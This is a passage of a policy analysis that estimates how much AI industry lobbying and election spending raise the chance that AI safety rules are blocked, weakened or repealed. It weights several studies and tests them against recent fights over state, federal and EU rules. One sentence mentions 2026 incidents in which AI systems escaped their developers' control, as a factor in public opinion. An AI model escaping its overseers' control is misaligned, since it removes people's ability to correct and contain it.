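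Eth argues that politicians already knew rich AI companies could pay for attacks, so they learned little from Leading the Future, but a large fund on the other side surprised them. He also argues that a public fight between two super PACs would draw attention to AI. Voters who follow the issue, most of whom want more regulation, are more likely to punish a politician for siding with the industry. In the example above, a politician who gave in would then lose 2 points instead of 1, and the same threat would fail.

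Events in 2026 mostly support the revised forecast. Sledge found that general election candidates were each trying to appear the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation. Bleeding the Future, a campaign that claims the backing of more than 50 grassroots organizations, asks politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, which suggests that accepting it has drawbacks. The network also spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin. Supporting a sponsor of an AI safety bill makes the network's threat to other sponsors less clear.

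Other safety groups joined in. Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and another new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Legislators who side with the industry now risk having money spent against them too.

But public anger about data centers and jobs, along with a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, also changed the politics of AI in 2026, so Public First can't take credit for all of the change. If the anger fades and the industry's money returns, deterrence could work again. Brown's victory has probably weakened Fairshake's threat too, since politicians have now seen a candidate win against $64 million in spending.

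For a state safety law, it seems reasonable to test a range in which political spending frightens zero to two of every hundred legislators, and to attribute only part of that effect to induced spending. The lower half of the range fits the evidence from 2026 better.

### Changing what the administration wants

In the 98-issue study, existing policy survived two years with a probability of 0.88 when the administration was not pushing for change and 0.29 when it was. Election money could therefore have a large effect by changing the president or the president's position. If the money raises the chance that an administration backs repeal by 2 percentage points, then

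Δ = 0.02 × (0.88 − 0.29) = 0.0118

or about 1.2 percentage points. This is six times the earlier central estimate for a 10% increase in lobbying. The subtraction works because money matters here only in the 2% of cases where it changes the administration's position.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The administration's support causes the whole difference between 0.88 and 0.29. If presidents' preference for fights they can win explains half of it, Δ falls to 0.6 points.
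- Any change in policy counts as a reversal, even a modest one that would leave most of a safety rule intact.
- An AI rule is as exposed as the average policy in the study. A rule with only a 7% chance of reversal under a neutral administration would have about a 58% chance under a hostile one, if the odds rise by the same factor of 18. Δ is then 1.0 point.
- The president has some power over the rule. A president cannot repeal a New York law, and would need Congress to preempt it or a court to strike it down.
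- The money affects reversal only through the administration's position. Any effect on Congress would come on top.

The 2 points are also an assumption, and probably much too high for one state law. If the middle estimate of $3 million in induced super PAC spending all went to advertisements for one presidential candidate, it would gain about 8,200 votes at $365 a vote. In a tied state with 5 million voters, that would add 0.16 points to the candidate's vote share and, with the same forecast error as before, about 1.6 points to the chance of winning the state. If the state has a 15% chance of deciding the presidency, the candidate's chance of becoming president rises by about 0.25 points. If that candidate is 40 points more likely than the opponent to back repeal, the chance that the administration backs repeal rises by 0.1 points, and Δ is only 0.06 percentage points.

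At the same rate, raising the chance by the full 2 points would take about $60 million, all spent in a state that might decide the election and unmatched by the other side. An industry could pay that for a national campaign against all state AI rules. Donors might also get the same result for less by persuading a president already in office, but the research on advertising can't show how much that would cost.

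As of early December 2026, the Trump administration opposes heavy regulation of AI but has begun to take some of the risks seriously. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models at its first meeting in October, Hashim and Irwin report. The task force also told the official Emil Michael to establish ways of reporting AI incidents. In early November, President Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

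That last statement doesn't justify applying the 0.29 to every state AI law. The figure is for policies that an administration was actively trying to change, and a general dislike of regulation is much weaker than a campaign for a particular preemption bill. A federal incident-reporting system could work alongside New York's reporting requirement, although the companies might cite the federal system as a reason to override the state's.

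The mixed position also means that more spending could have an effect. If the president were already certain to push for preemption, more spending could not raise that chance, and the executive route would add nothing to Δ even though the rule would be in much greater danger.

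## Combining the estimates in a worked example

Suppose Congress has adopted an AI safety rule that will do 10 units of good a year for ten years. Its supporters want to know how much the companies' reaction has raised the chance of repeal over the next two years. The baseline probability is 7%, the figure that Kang's estimates imply for a deregulatory policy in one Congress. The companies would have spent $10 million lobbying against the rule in any case, and the 7% already reflects that spending. The rule then prompts them to spend another $10 million, all of it on seeking repeal, which is the amount Gizmodo reports for Build American AI's campaign to override state laws.

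### Three estimates of the effect

Assume for now that the companies spend all the new money on lobbying, so their lobbying doubles from $10 million to $20 million.

In Kang's formula, the companies' lobbying has a weight, which is compared with a weight of 1 for Congress's own inclination:

weight before = 6.73 × 10⁻⁶ × 10,000,000^0.2885 = 0.000704

weight after = 6.73 × 10⁻⁶ × 20,000,000^0.2885 = 0.000860

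Δ = (0.000860 − 0.000704) × (1 − 0.07) = 0.000145

Δ is about 0.015 percentage points. Sampling error in the first coefficient alone gives a range of 0.008 to 0.021 points. More of the uncertainty comes from assuming that a formula fitted to energy policy also works for AI, and that all the companies count as one spender. If the new $10 million came from a separate industry, Δ would be about 0.065 points.

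Kang also estimated a version that combines related policies into 146 groups, because lobbying on one policy may affect related ones. In that version, the coefficient for supporters of a change is eight times as large, and the same calculation gives about 0.14 points. A whole safety rule is probably more like one of these groups than like a single tax credit. But the coefficient's standard error is almost as large as the coefficient itself, so the main formula is still the better starting point.

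The 98-issue study gives an odds ratio of 2.3 for a challenger that moves from the 20th percentile of comparative resource advantage to the 80th:

odds before = 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.0753

odds after the whole move = 0.0753 × 2.3 = 0.173, a probability of 14.8%

odds after half the move = 0.0753 × 2.3^0.5 = 0.114, a probability of 10.2%

So Δ is about 8 points for the whole move and 3 points for half of it. The revised odds ratio of 1.9, which is probably the better figure, gives 5.5 and 2.4 points.

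The weakest step in this example is the guess about how far $10 million would move the companies up the index. The two percentiles are about 1.16 index points apart, so to cover half that distance, the companies would have to raise almost six of the index's ten items by one standard deviation. Doubling a lobbying budget would probably raise only a few. If three items rose by one standard deviation, the companies would cover about a quarter of the distance, and if only one did, about a tenth. Assuming they cover half the distance is therefore generous, and assuming they cover all of it is close to a worst case.

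The remaining estimate borrows the odds ratio of about 1.7 that EPIC's figures imply for the Waxman–Markey climate bill:

odds after = 0.0753 × 1.7 = 0.128, a probability of 11.3%

Δ is then about 4 points. This is a high case, because the 1.7 compares the full lobbying on the bill, more than $700 million, with no lobbying at all, and Gabbatiss reports that no other policy attracted as much lobbying between 2000 and 2016. The companies whose lobbying hurt the bill's chances were also trying to block a bill, which may be easier than repealing a law.

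We can correct for this with the odds ratio of 1.09 calculated earlier for the case in which each of the bill's opponents doubles its budget. It gives a Δ of 0.6 points. Taking one-seventieth of the effect instead would be wrong, because an early $10 million probably had more effect than a late one. emLab, the research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Meng works, reports diminishing returns to lobbying for both winners and losers.

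### Weighting the models

The estimates run from 0.015 points to almost 8, so the analyst has to decide how much to trust each one. These weights are a judgment:

| Estimate | Odds ratio | Δ, in percentage points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang's main formula | 1.002 | 0.015 | 45% |
| 98-issue study, a tenth of the move | 1.07 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 98-issue study, half the move | 1.38 | 2.4 | 20% |
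| 98-issue study, the whole move | 1.9 | 5.5 | 5% |
| Waxman–Markey | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10% |

Multiplying each Δ by its weight and adding up gives 1.3 percentage points.

Kang's formula gets a large weight because it is the only one of the three that takes dollars as an input, and because Kang modeled the companies' choice of where to spend. Kang warns against generalizing to other issues or other Congresses, though the model fit the next two Congresses reasonably well. The 98-issue study covers many subjects and has real outcomes, but using it requires guessing the distance moved. The Waxman–Markey estimate comes from a single bill, which was a close fight. Meng recalls that Democrats were only a handful of votes short in the Senate.

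The studies' estimates of returns are much closer than their estimates of how spending affects the chance of passage. The early version of the climate study in Rode's abstract reports average returns above 400%, about three times Kang's figure, whereas the estimated effects on passage differ by a factor of more than 200. Much of the gap in the estimated effects must therefore come from differences in the stakes and the sums spent, which is a reason not to dismiss either study.

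Other weights are defensible. Giving Kang 30%, the 98-issue study 50% and Waxman–Markey 20% would raise the answer to 1.8 points, and giving them 60%, 35% and 5% would lower it to 0.9. The odds ratio of 1.2 suggested earlier for a doubling of lobbying also gives 1.3 points, but this isn't independent confirmation because the ratio came from much of the same evidence.

Forecasters also disagree about how to average. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes *linear pooling*, which averages the probabilities, and *logarithmic pooling*, which averages the logarithms of the odds and so gives more influence to a forecast close to zero. Logarithmic pooling typically does better on real forecasts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for linear pooling, the simpler method, using the case of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%. Linear pooling gives 5.5%, and logarithmic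 pooling gives about 3.2%.

Linear pooling suits this problem because the aim is to find an expected loss, which is the average of the models' losses weighted by each model's chance of being right. A model with a 45% chance gets a weight of 45%, and one with a 10% chance gets 10%. Logarithmic pooling gives nearly the same result here, a new probability of repeal of 8.1% compared with 8.3% for linear pooling. Taking a geometric average of the Δs themselves would change the result much more. For Kang and Waxman–Markey with equal weights, the geometric average is 0.25 points, while the ordinary average is 2.2.

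### Carrying the uncertainty through

The 7% baseline is uncertain too. A simple simulation can combine this uncertainty with the choice of model. It picks a baseline at random, picks a model according to its weight, calculates Δ, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst reports the average and spread of the results.

Because each input has only a few possible values, listing every combination gives the same answer as a very long simulation. The table assumes a 25% chance that the baseline is 3%, a 50% chance that it is 7%, and a 25% chance that it is 15%. The entries are Δ in percentage points.

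| Estimate (weight) | Baseline 3% | Baseline 7% | Baseline 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang (45%) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 98 issues, a tenth of the move (20%) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 98 issues, half the move (20%) | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 98 issues, the whole move (5%) | 2.6 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| Waxman–Markey (10%) | 2.0 | 4.3 | 8.1 |

The average is 1.4 points, and 80% of the results lie between 0.01 and 4.6. The median is only about 0.3, because nearly half the weight is on a model in which the spending has almost no effect. An analyst should use the average to calculate an expected loss, since it includes the unlikely cases in which the spending does a lot of damage. But giving only the average would be misleading, because there is about a 65% chance that the true effect is below 1 point.

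The simulation treats the baseline and the effect of money as independent, but they may not be. If company spending has the most effect on the rules that are already easiest to repeal, high values of the two will tend to occur together, and the average and upper end of the range should be higher than the simulation's.

### Adding elections without counting a dollar twice

Now suppose the companies spend $6 million of the new money on lobbying and $4 million on advertisements in a tied Senate race. Only the $6 million counts as new lobbying, so lobbying rises by 60%, from $10 million to $16 million. The analyst enters $16 million in Kang's formula and raises each odds ratio to the power 0.68, because a 60% increase is 0.68 of a doubling. The average effect of lobbying falls from 1.4 points to 0.9.

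The Senate race itself adds little. At $200 a vote, $4 million gains 20,000 votes. If 1.7 million people vote, that is 1.2 percentage points of the vote, which raises the chance of winning a tied race by about 12 points. If the companies' candidate is 40 points more likely than the opponent to vote for repeal, the spending adds an expected 0.046 votes for repeal.

We can use the earlier example of a 100-member chamber to convert votes into a chance of repeal. The bill in that example had a 31% chance of passing the chamber and then a 25% chance of getting past the other chamber and the president, or about 8% overall, which is close to the 7% here. One more vote raised the overall chance by about 0.9 percentage points. Spending the $4 million on the Senate race therefore adds 0.04 points, or about 0.02 if the new senator arrives halfway through the two years. Spending it on a close presidential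 race instead would add about 0.08 points at the rate calculated earlier.

Senators' fear of AI money probably adds more than the race itself. If that fear moves one senator to support repeal, and this $4 million accounts for a fifth of it, the spending adds 0.2 votes for repeal, or about 0.18 points. Both inputs are guesses. The race and the fear together add about 0.2 points, which brings the total for lobbying and elections to 1.1 points.

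The two election effects can be added together because the same advertisement can defeat one politician and frighten another. Also leaving the $4 million in the lobbying calculation would count it twice and give 1.6 points. A smaller overlap is harder to remove. The index in the 98-issue study includes campaign contributions, so if the companies gave part of the $4 million directly to candidates, the study's odds ratio would already include some of that money's effect.

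The result to report is a rise of about 1 percentage point, with a range from 0.2 to a little over 3.

### The same money against a pending rule

Suppose Congress has not yet adopted the rule, and it has a 30% chance of passing. The companies again double their lobbying from $10 million to $20 million, but now they are defending the status quo, so the odds ratio from the 98-issue study is 4.9:

odds of passage before = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429

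odds after the whole move = 0.429 / 4.9 = 0.0875, a probability of 8%

odds after half the move = 0.429 / 4.9^0.5 = 0.194, a probability of 16%

Kang's formula has a larger coefficient for opponents, which now applies to the companies' spending. The table uses the same weights as before, and all the new money again goes to lobbying.

| Estimate | Rise in the chance of repeal, from 7% | Fall in the chance of passage, from 30% |
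|---|---|---|
| Kang | 0.015 points | 0.11 points |
| 98 issues, a tenth of the move | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 98 issues, half the move | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| 98 issues, the whole move | 5.5 | 22.0 |
| Waxman–Markey | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| Weighted average | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The same $10 million does about four times as much damage to the pending rule. Part of the difference comes from the starting probabilities. For half the move, the challengers' odds ratio of 1.38 changes a 7% probability by 2.4 points, but it would change a 30% probability by 6.3 points. The rest of the increase, from 6.3 to 13.8 points, comes from assuming that money helps defenders more than challengers.

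That assumption is much less certain than the arithmetic. The 4.9 estimate has a sampling range of 1.4 to 17, which would put the rule's chance of passing anywhere from 23% down to about 2%, and Kang's alternative formula gives opponents almost no advantage. A cautious analyst could use the same odds ratio for blocking and repeal, and the pending rule's chances would still fall more than the enacted rule's.

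### Other rules and the supporters' response

The $4 million of election money can also hurt other rules. Suppose the same politicians would vote on repealing four more federal AI rules of equal value. If the election money raises each rule's chance of repeal by the same 0.2 points, the total damage rises from 1.1 points on one rule to the equivalent of 1.9. The $6 million of lobbying affects only one rule if the lobbyists ask only for that rule's repeal. If they ask for a single bill that repeals all five, the chance of repeal rises by the full 1.1 points for every rule, and the total is 5.5.

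Companies may also fund the new fight by spending less on old ones. Suppose they move the whole $10 million from a campaign against another rule, cutting their lobbying there from $40 million to $30 million. If that rule had a 7% chance of repeal, and each doubling of lobbying multiplies the odds by 1.2, its chance of repeal falls by about 0.5 percentage points. That would offset more than a third of the 1.3-point rise for the new target. But Stan reports that Leading the Future still had over $20 million at the end of the 2026 cycle, so it could have paid for another fight of this size without cutting its spending elsewhere.

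Dividing a political fund equally among its possible targets is also a mistake. Sledge found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Alex Bores. Assuming an equal split across races would have badly underestimated the spending in his race and overestimated it in most of the others.

Supporters' spending lowers the estimate. If they respond to the $6 million of new lobbying with $3 million of their own, and each dollar they spend offsets one of the companies' dollars, net opposition lobbying rises only from $10 million to $13 million. At the 7% baseline, this cuts the weighted effect of lobbying from 0.8 points to 0.4.

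Kang's formula takes the two sums separately. If the supporters had not lobbied before, their $3 million lowers the chance of repeal by about 0.08 points, while the companies' $6 million raises it by only 0.01. In this model, provoking the companies makes repeal slightly less likely, because the supporters are now defending the status quo. The 0.4-point figure above already includes this result.

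Supporters' money offsets the companies' spending only if it can be used for the same kind of political activity. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not go to elections. Such a gift could pay for lobbying or issue advertising, but an analyst should not subtract it from the companies' election spending.

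### Expected loss and the break-even point

If Congress repeals the rule, it will do so on average about one year into the two-year period, when 90 of the rule's 100 units of value remain. So V is 90, and without any response from supporters the expected loss is

0.011 × 90 = 1.0 unit

or about 1% of what the rule was worth. At the top of the range, a Δ of 3.2 points, the loss is 2.9 units.

The supporters may also want to know how large Δ would have to be before they should regret winning. Let G be the value of the rule if it survives, p the baseline probability and C the cost of the campaign, measured by what the same money and effort could have achieved elsewhere. Let D be the total value of any other rules whose risk rises by the same Δ. The win is worth

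G − (p + Δ)V − ΔD − C

Only the increase in risk counts against the other rules, since they were already in some danger. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even point:

Δ at break-even = (G − C − pV) / (V + D)

Suppose the campaign cost the equivalent of 20 units. If no other rule is affected, the break-even Δ is (100 − 20 − 6.3) / 90, or 82 percentage points. The chance of repeal would have to exceed 89% for the supporters to have been better off losing. Repeal mostly removes the benefits of the win, so the threat of it is rarely a good reason to avoid winning.

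Damage to other rules can change this conclusion. If ten other rules, each with 90 units left, face the same increase in risk, the break-even Δ falls to 7.4 points. At the central estimate of 1.1 points, the win would be a mistake only if it endangered more than 70 such rules. At 3.2 points, the threshold is about 25. The calculation covers only two years, so an analyst taking a longer view should subtract from G the expected losses from later repeals.

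The estimates can also help supporters decide how much of the rule to give up to avoid the companies' reaction. Suppose a weaker version would prompt no spending. Avoiding the reaction is worth only about 1% of the rule's value once the rule is safely adopted, but far more while it is pending. The reaction lowers the strong version's chance of passing from 30% to 24.5%, so a weaker version that kept the 30% chance would be the better choice if it preserved more than about 82% of the value. Supporters should therefore make most of their compromises before the vote, and only where a concession would reduce the opposition.

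### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. The starting point is the 1.3-point weighted average for repeal, which assumes that all $10 million is spent on lobbying and that supporters don't respond.

| Input | Change | Δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | All weight on Kang, or all on Waxman–Markey | 0.015 to 4.3 |
| Distance moved in the 98-issue study | A tenth, or the whole distance | 0.6 to 2.9 |
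| Odds ratio for the whole distance | 0.95 to 3.7, its range from sampling error | 0.4 to 2.5 |
| Baseline probability | 3% to 15% | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| Induced spending | $5 million to $20 million | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Existing opposition | $20 million to $5 million | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Method of averaging | Logarithmic or linear | 1.1 to 1.3 |

Better evidence on the effect of spending would help more than better accounting of the money. Still, existing opposition, which analysts often forget to estimate, matters as much as induced spending because the odds depend on the ratio between the two. The rule's value, V, isn't in the table because it doesn't affect Δ. But the expected loss is proportional to V, so overestimating or underestimating V by a factor of two doubles or halves the estimated loss.

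In this example, the two highest estimates have only 15% of the weight but produce 55% of the average effect. An analyst who took Kang's result to mean that money does not matter would therefore ignore the cases responsible for most of the expected loss. That assumption would usually be close enough for the repeal of a rule with a secure majority behind it, but it is a worse mistake for a pending rule, where the weighted average is a fall of 5.5 points.

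A fixed rate per million dollars is no better. If $10 million adds 1.3 points, the rate is 0.13 points per million, and $700 million would raise the chance of repeal from 7% to 98%. With an odds ratio of 1.2 for each doubling, the same $700 million would raise it to only about 19%. A rate based on a very small sum is even worse. If every $1,000 had the same effect as the first $1,000 in Kang's model, $3 million would add 15 points instead of 0.05.

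The advocacy group ControlAI made a similar estimate for its own side in a fundraising post, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The group guessed that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30%. If the chance rose in proportion to spending, that budget would make the ban certain. The two guesses imply an odds ratio of about 1.5 for each doubling of the budget, which is moderately higher than the 1.2 used here.

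Readers objected that the post gave no reason for choosing 30% over 3%. One of its writers replied that they had considered the main barriers and the chance of getting past each, but had then relied on instinct because listing more barriers can make the estimate as low as one likes. The election calculation above has the same weakness, since its steps multiply to a very small number and adding more could make almost any campaign look harmless.

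## Testing the method against fights over AI rules

In the worked example, the estimated effect of $10 million in new spending was about one percentage point, which is far too small to detect in a handful of real cases. Those cases can still show whether the baseline probability was realistic, who made the decision, and whether opponents got a repeal or something milder.

| Rule | What opponents sought | Main opponents | Who decided | Position in early December 2026 |
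|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Blocking | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms | Governor | Vetoed in 2024; the milder SB 53 is in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Weakening before signature | AI companies and investors | Governor | Milder version takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Delay, then repeal | Business groups, xAI, Justice Department | Legislature and governor | Replaced by a narrower law |
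| President Biden's 2023 AI order | Revocation | Republican Party, some technology investors | President | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
| State AI laws in general | Preemption | Technology companies, White House | Congress | No federal statute |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Delay | European and American companies | Parliament and member governments | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

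The next table compares the fights on four points, on the assumption that companies outspent the supporters of each rule. This is likely but hard to document for each fight.

| Fight | Status quo held? | Richer side won? | Executive decided? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blocked, then a milder law |
| RAISE Act | No | Partly | Yes | Dilution |
| Colorado | No | Partly | Partly | Delay, then replacement |
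| Biden's order | No | Unclear | Yes | Repeal |
| Preemption | Yes | No | No | No override so far |
| EU AI Act | No | Partly | Partly | Delay |

### Fights that one official decided

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom vetoes roughly one bill in six. Adjusting that rate by the 98-issue study's odds ratio of 4.9 for defenders of the status quo gives about a 50% chance of a veto. Using the central odds ratio of 1.5 for a doubling of lobbying instead gives 23%. Both estimates make a veto a serious possibility, but neither is high enough to predict one confidently.

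Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It lacks SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. If SB 1047 would have done 10 units of good a year for ten years, and SB 53 does half as much a year for the last nine of those years, the veto prevented 55 units of good rather than 100.

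In New York, the governor's veto power helped weaken the bill without killing it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It also made one threshold stricter. The original bill covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, while the statute quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) covers those that harm more than 50.

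AlgeriaTech dates the amendment to March 27, 2026, three months after the signature. This was partial blocking, since the two sides had settled the changes before the bill became law, but an analyst who counts from the signature would record it as a very fast reversal. New York's attorney general has since announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act, in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

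President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and President Trump did so on his first day in office. Because Trump had about an even chance of winning the election, an analyst should have put the chance of revocation at about 50%. Assuming a constant 5% chance of revocation a year would have given only 6% for the 15 months the order lasted. Later presidents revoked about a quarter of past executive orders, so an estimate based on that record would also have been too low. Political money mattered here only if it helped Trump win or influenced the promise to repeal the order.

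### Laws that had not yet taken effect

Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis said he had reservations when he signed it, and in August 2025 the state delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that applies from January 1, 2027.

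LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) calls Colorado's new law a repeal and replacement, while PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) calls it a refinement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That makes the change a serious weakening, and so a reversal. Opponents may win more. In October, business groups complained about the short time allowed to comply with the attorney general's proposed rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that month that enforcement was suspended after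 xAI sued.

A baseline of 5% a year gives about 10% for the two years between the first law and its replacement. The governor's reservations and the long wait before the start date were both visible in 2024. Under the method, each is a reason to raise the baseline, but the method has no rule for how much to raise it.

The European Union also changed its rules shortly before they were due to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loans. The European Parliament and the member governments failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the EU published the amendment on July 24, which was nine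 days before the original deadline.

The compliance deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems was extended by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for those built into products such as lifts and toys was extended by a year, to August 2, 2028. If a rule is worth 10 units a year and its end date stays the same, a 16-month delay loses about 13 units.

The delay hardly touched the parts of the act closest to AI safety. The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, still received its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026 (ComplexDiscovery). The amendment also added new bans and expanded the office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For an analyst studying rules for frontier models, this delay therefore doesn't count as a full reversal of those rules.

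SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and California has not weakened it. This is only one law, but the contrast with Colorado and the EU suggests that a short wait between signing and taking effect protects a rule.

### Seven attempts to override the states

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Pause on state AI laws in the federal budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
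| December 2025 | Provision in the annual defense bill | Left out |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states | Justice Department joined the Colorado suit; no ruling |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a national standard | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | House draft with three-year preemption | Narrower bill followed |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI laws | Still a proposal |
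| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Pending; a sponsor wants to keep stricter state laws |

Congress refused to block state AI laws through the defense bill, even though the companies had money and the White House's support. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes the coalition behind the provision as powerful. An industry association supplied an estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). But the issue split Republicans. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called the measure "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to StateScoop. Some lawmakers didn't want to block state laws without a national framework to replace them, according to Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

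The 99–1 vote understates the first attempt's chance of passing. The House had passed a ten-year pause as part of the budget bill, and Senate negotiators had considered cutting it to five years. When that compromise collapsed, even Senator Ted Cruz, the pause's main advocate, voted to remove it. An analyst who used 99–1 in the 100-member chamber example would conclude that the pause had been 49 votes short, even though a slightly different deal might have passed.

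The method would have done badly here with the 98-issue study's figures for presidential support, which raise the chance of preemption from 7% to 58%. Congress has not passed preemption, and its term ends on January 3, 2027. One miss doesn't make a 58% forecast unreasonable, but the multiplier probably needs to be smaller when the president's own party is divided.

Some preemption bills would also do less damage than others. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission opposed the June draft within hours. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from that draft. The act bars only "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate at least two of these areas, so their survival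 may depend on what counts as "new".

In return, the bill would let the federal government restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If that power did more good than the state duties it displaced, preemption would be expected to do more good than harm. On November 19, Trahan, one of the two sponsors, called for the bill to set only a minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January.

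### Did lobbying change the text?

A law that changes soon after a lobbying campaign may have changed for other reasons. The evidence that lobbying caused the change is stronger if the lobbyists asked for specific wording on a known date, a later draft contains that wording, and no other explanation fully accounts for the change.

SB 1047 comes closest to a test of the method. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators, among other things, to stop the state from suing before any harm had occurred and to drop plans for a new regulator. The August amendments largely made both changes, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, publicly credited Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its lobbying weakened the bill but also led to its partial support, so it would be wrong to count that lobbying simply as opposition.

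In New York, Leading the Future announced its campaign against Alex Bores about a month before Hochul signed the act. That timing can't distinguish intimidation from Hochul's own explanation, that New York should match California, because SB 53 was by then available to copy.

Colorado replaced its law five weeks after xAI sued. Neither the lawsuit nor Trump's executive order can explain the law's first delay, which preceded both and came eight months before the suit. A researcher could test whether the lawsuit affected the replacement by comparing drafts written before April 9 with the text Polis signed. The Justice Department argued that the law compelled unconstitutional discrimination, so late changes to the duty to prevent discrimination would be stronger evidence of the lawsuit's influence than late changes to consumer notices.

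In Europe, dozens of companies asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The Commission refused, then proposed a similar delay four months later. But the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were also late, which might have forced a delay without any lobbying. Lobbying probably helped in all these places, but only California's amendments provide a clear record of its effect.

### How far off was the baseline?

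The six fights include five AI rules that governments adopted: Biden's order, Colorado's AI Act, the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Their combined time from adoption to reversal, or to December 2026 if not reversed, is 7.4 years. Three of the five were reversed, if the EU delay counts as a reversal. At a 5% yearly risk of reversal, we would expect about 0.4 reversals, and the chance of three or more is under 1%. Even at 10% a year, that chance is about 4%. If we leave out the EU delay as too mild, the chance of at least two reversals at 5% a year is about 5%.

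Of the five rules, only Biden's order was repealed without a replacement. The other four were laws, and if each had a 2% yearly risk of such a repeal, there would be an 88% chance that all four would survive the time observed. The cases are therefore consistent with the 2% baseline for repeal, but also with many other figures. The broader 5% baseline seems too low for prominent rules that have not yet taken effect.

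One way to revise the original 5% is to give it the same weight as a record of one reversal in 20 years. Adding three reversals in 7.4 years makes four in 27.4, or about 15% a year. That is probably too high, because these cases became famous partly by being attacked and changed. States adopted roughly a hundred AI measures in 2025, and most drew no national attention. Even among laws for frontier models, Illinois's SB 315, which Chip Dispatch says starts in 2027, is much less well known than New York's. About 10% a year seems reasonable for a prominent rule before its start date, and 5% afterward.

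The cases aren't independent either. Trump's victory in 2024 led to the revocation of Biden's order, White House support for preemption and the Justice Department's role in Colorado. A different election result might have changed the outcomes of half the cases in the table. The six fights can show that the baseline is badly wrong or that the method omits a kind of reversal, but they can't measure the effect of an extra dollar of industry spending.

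### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

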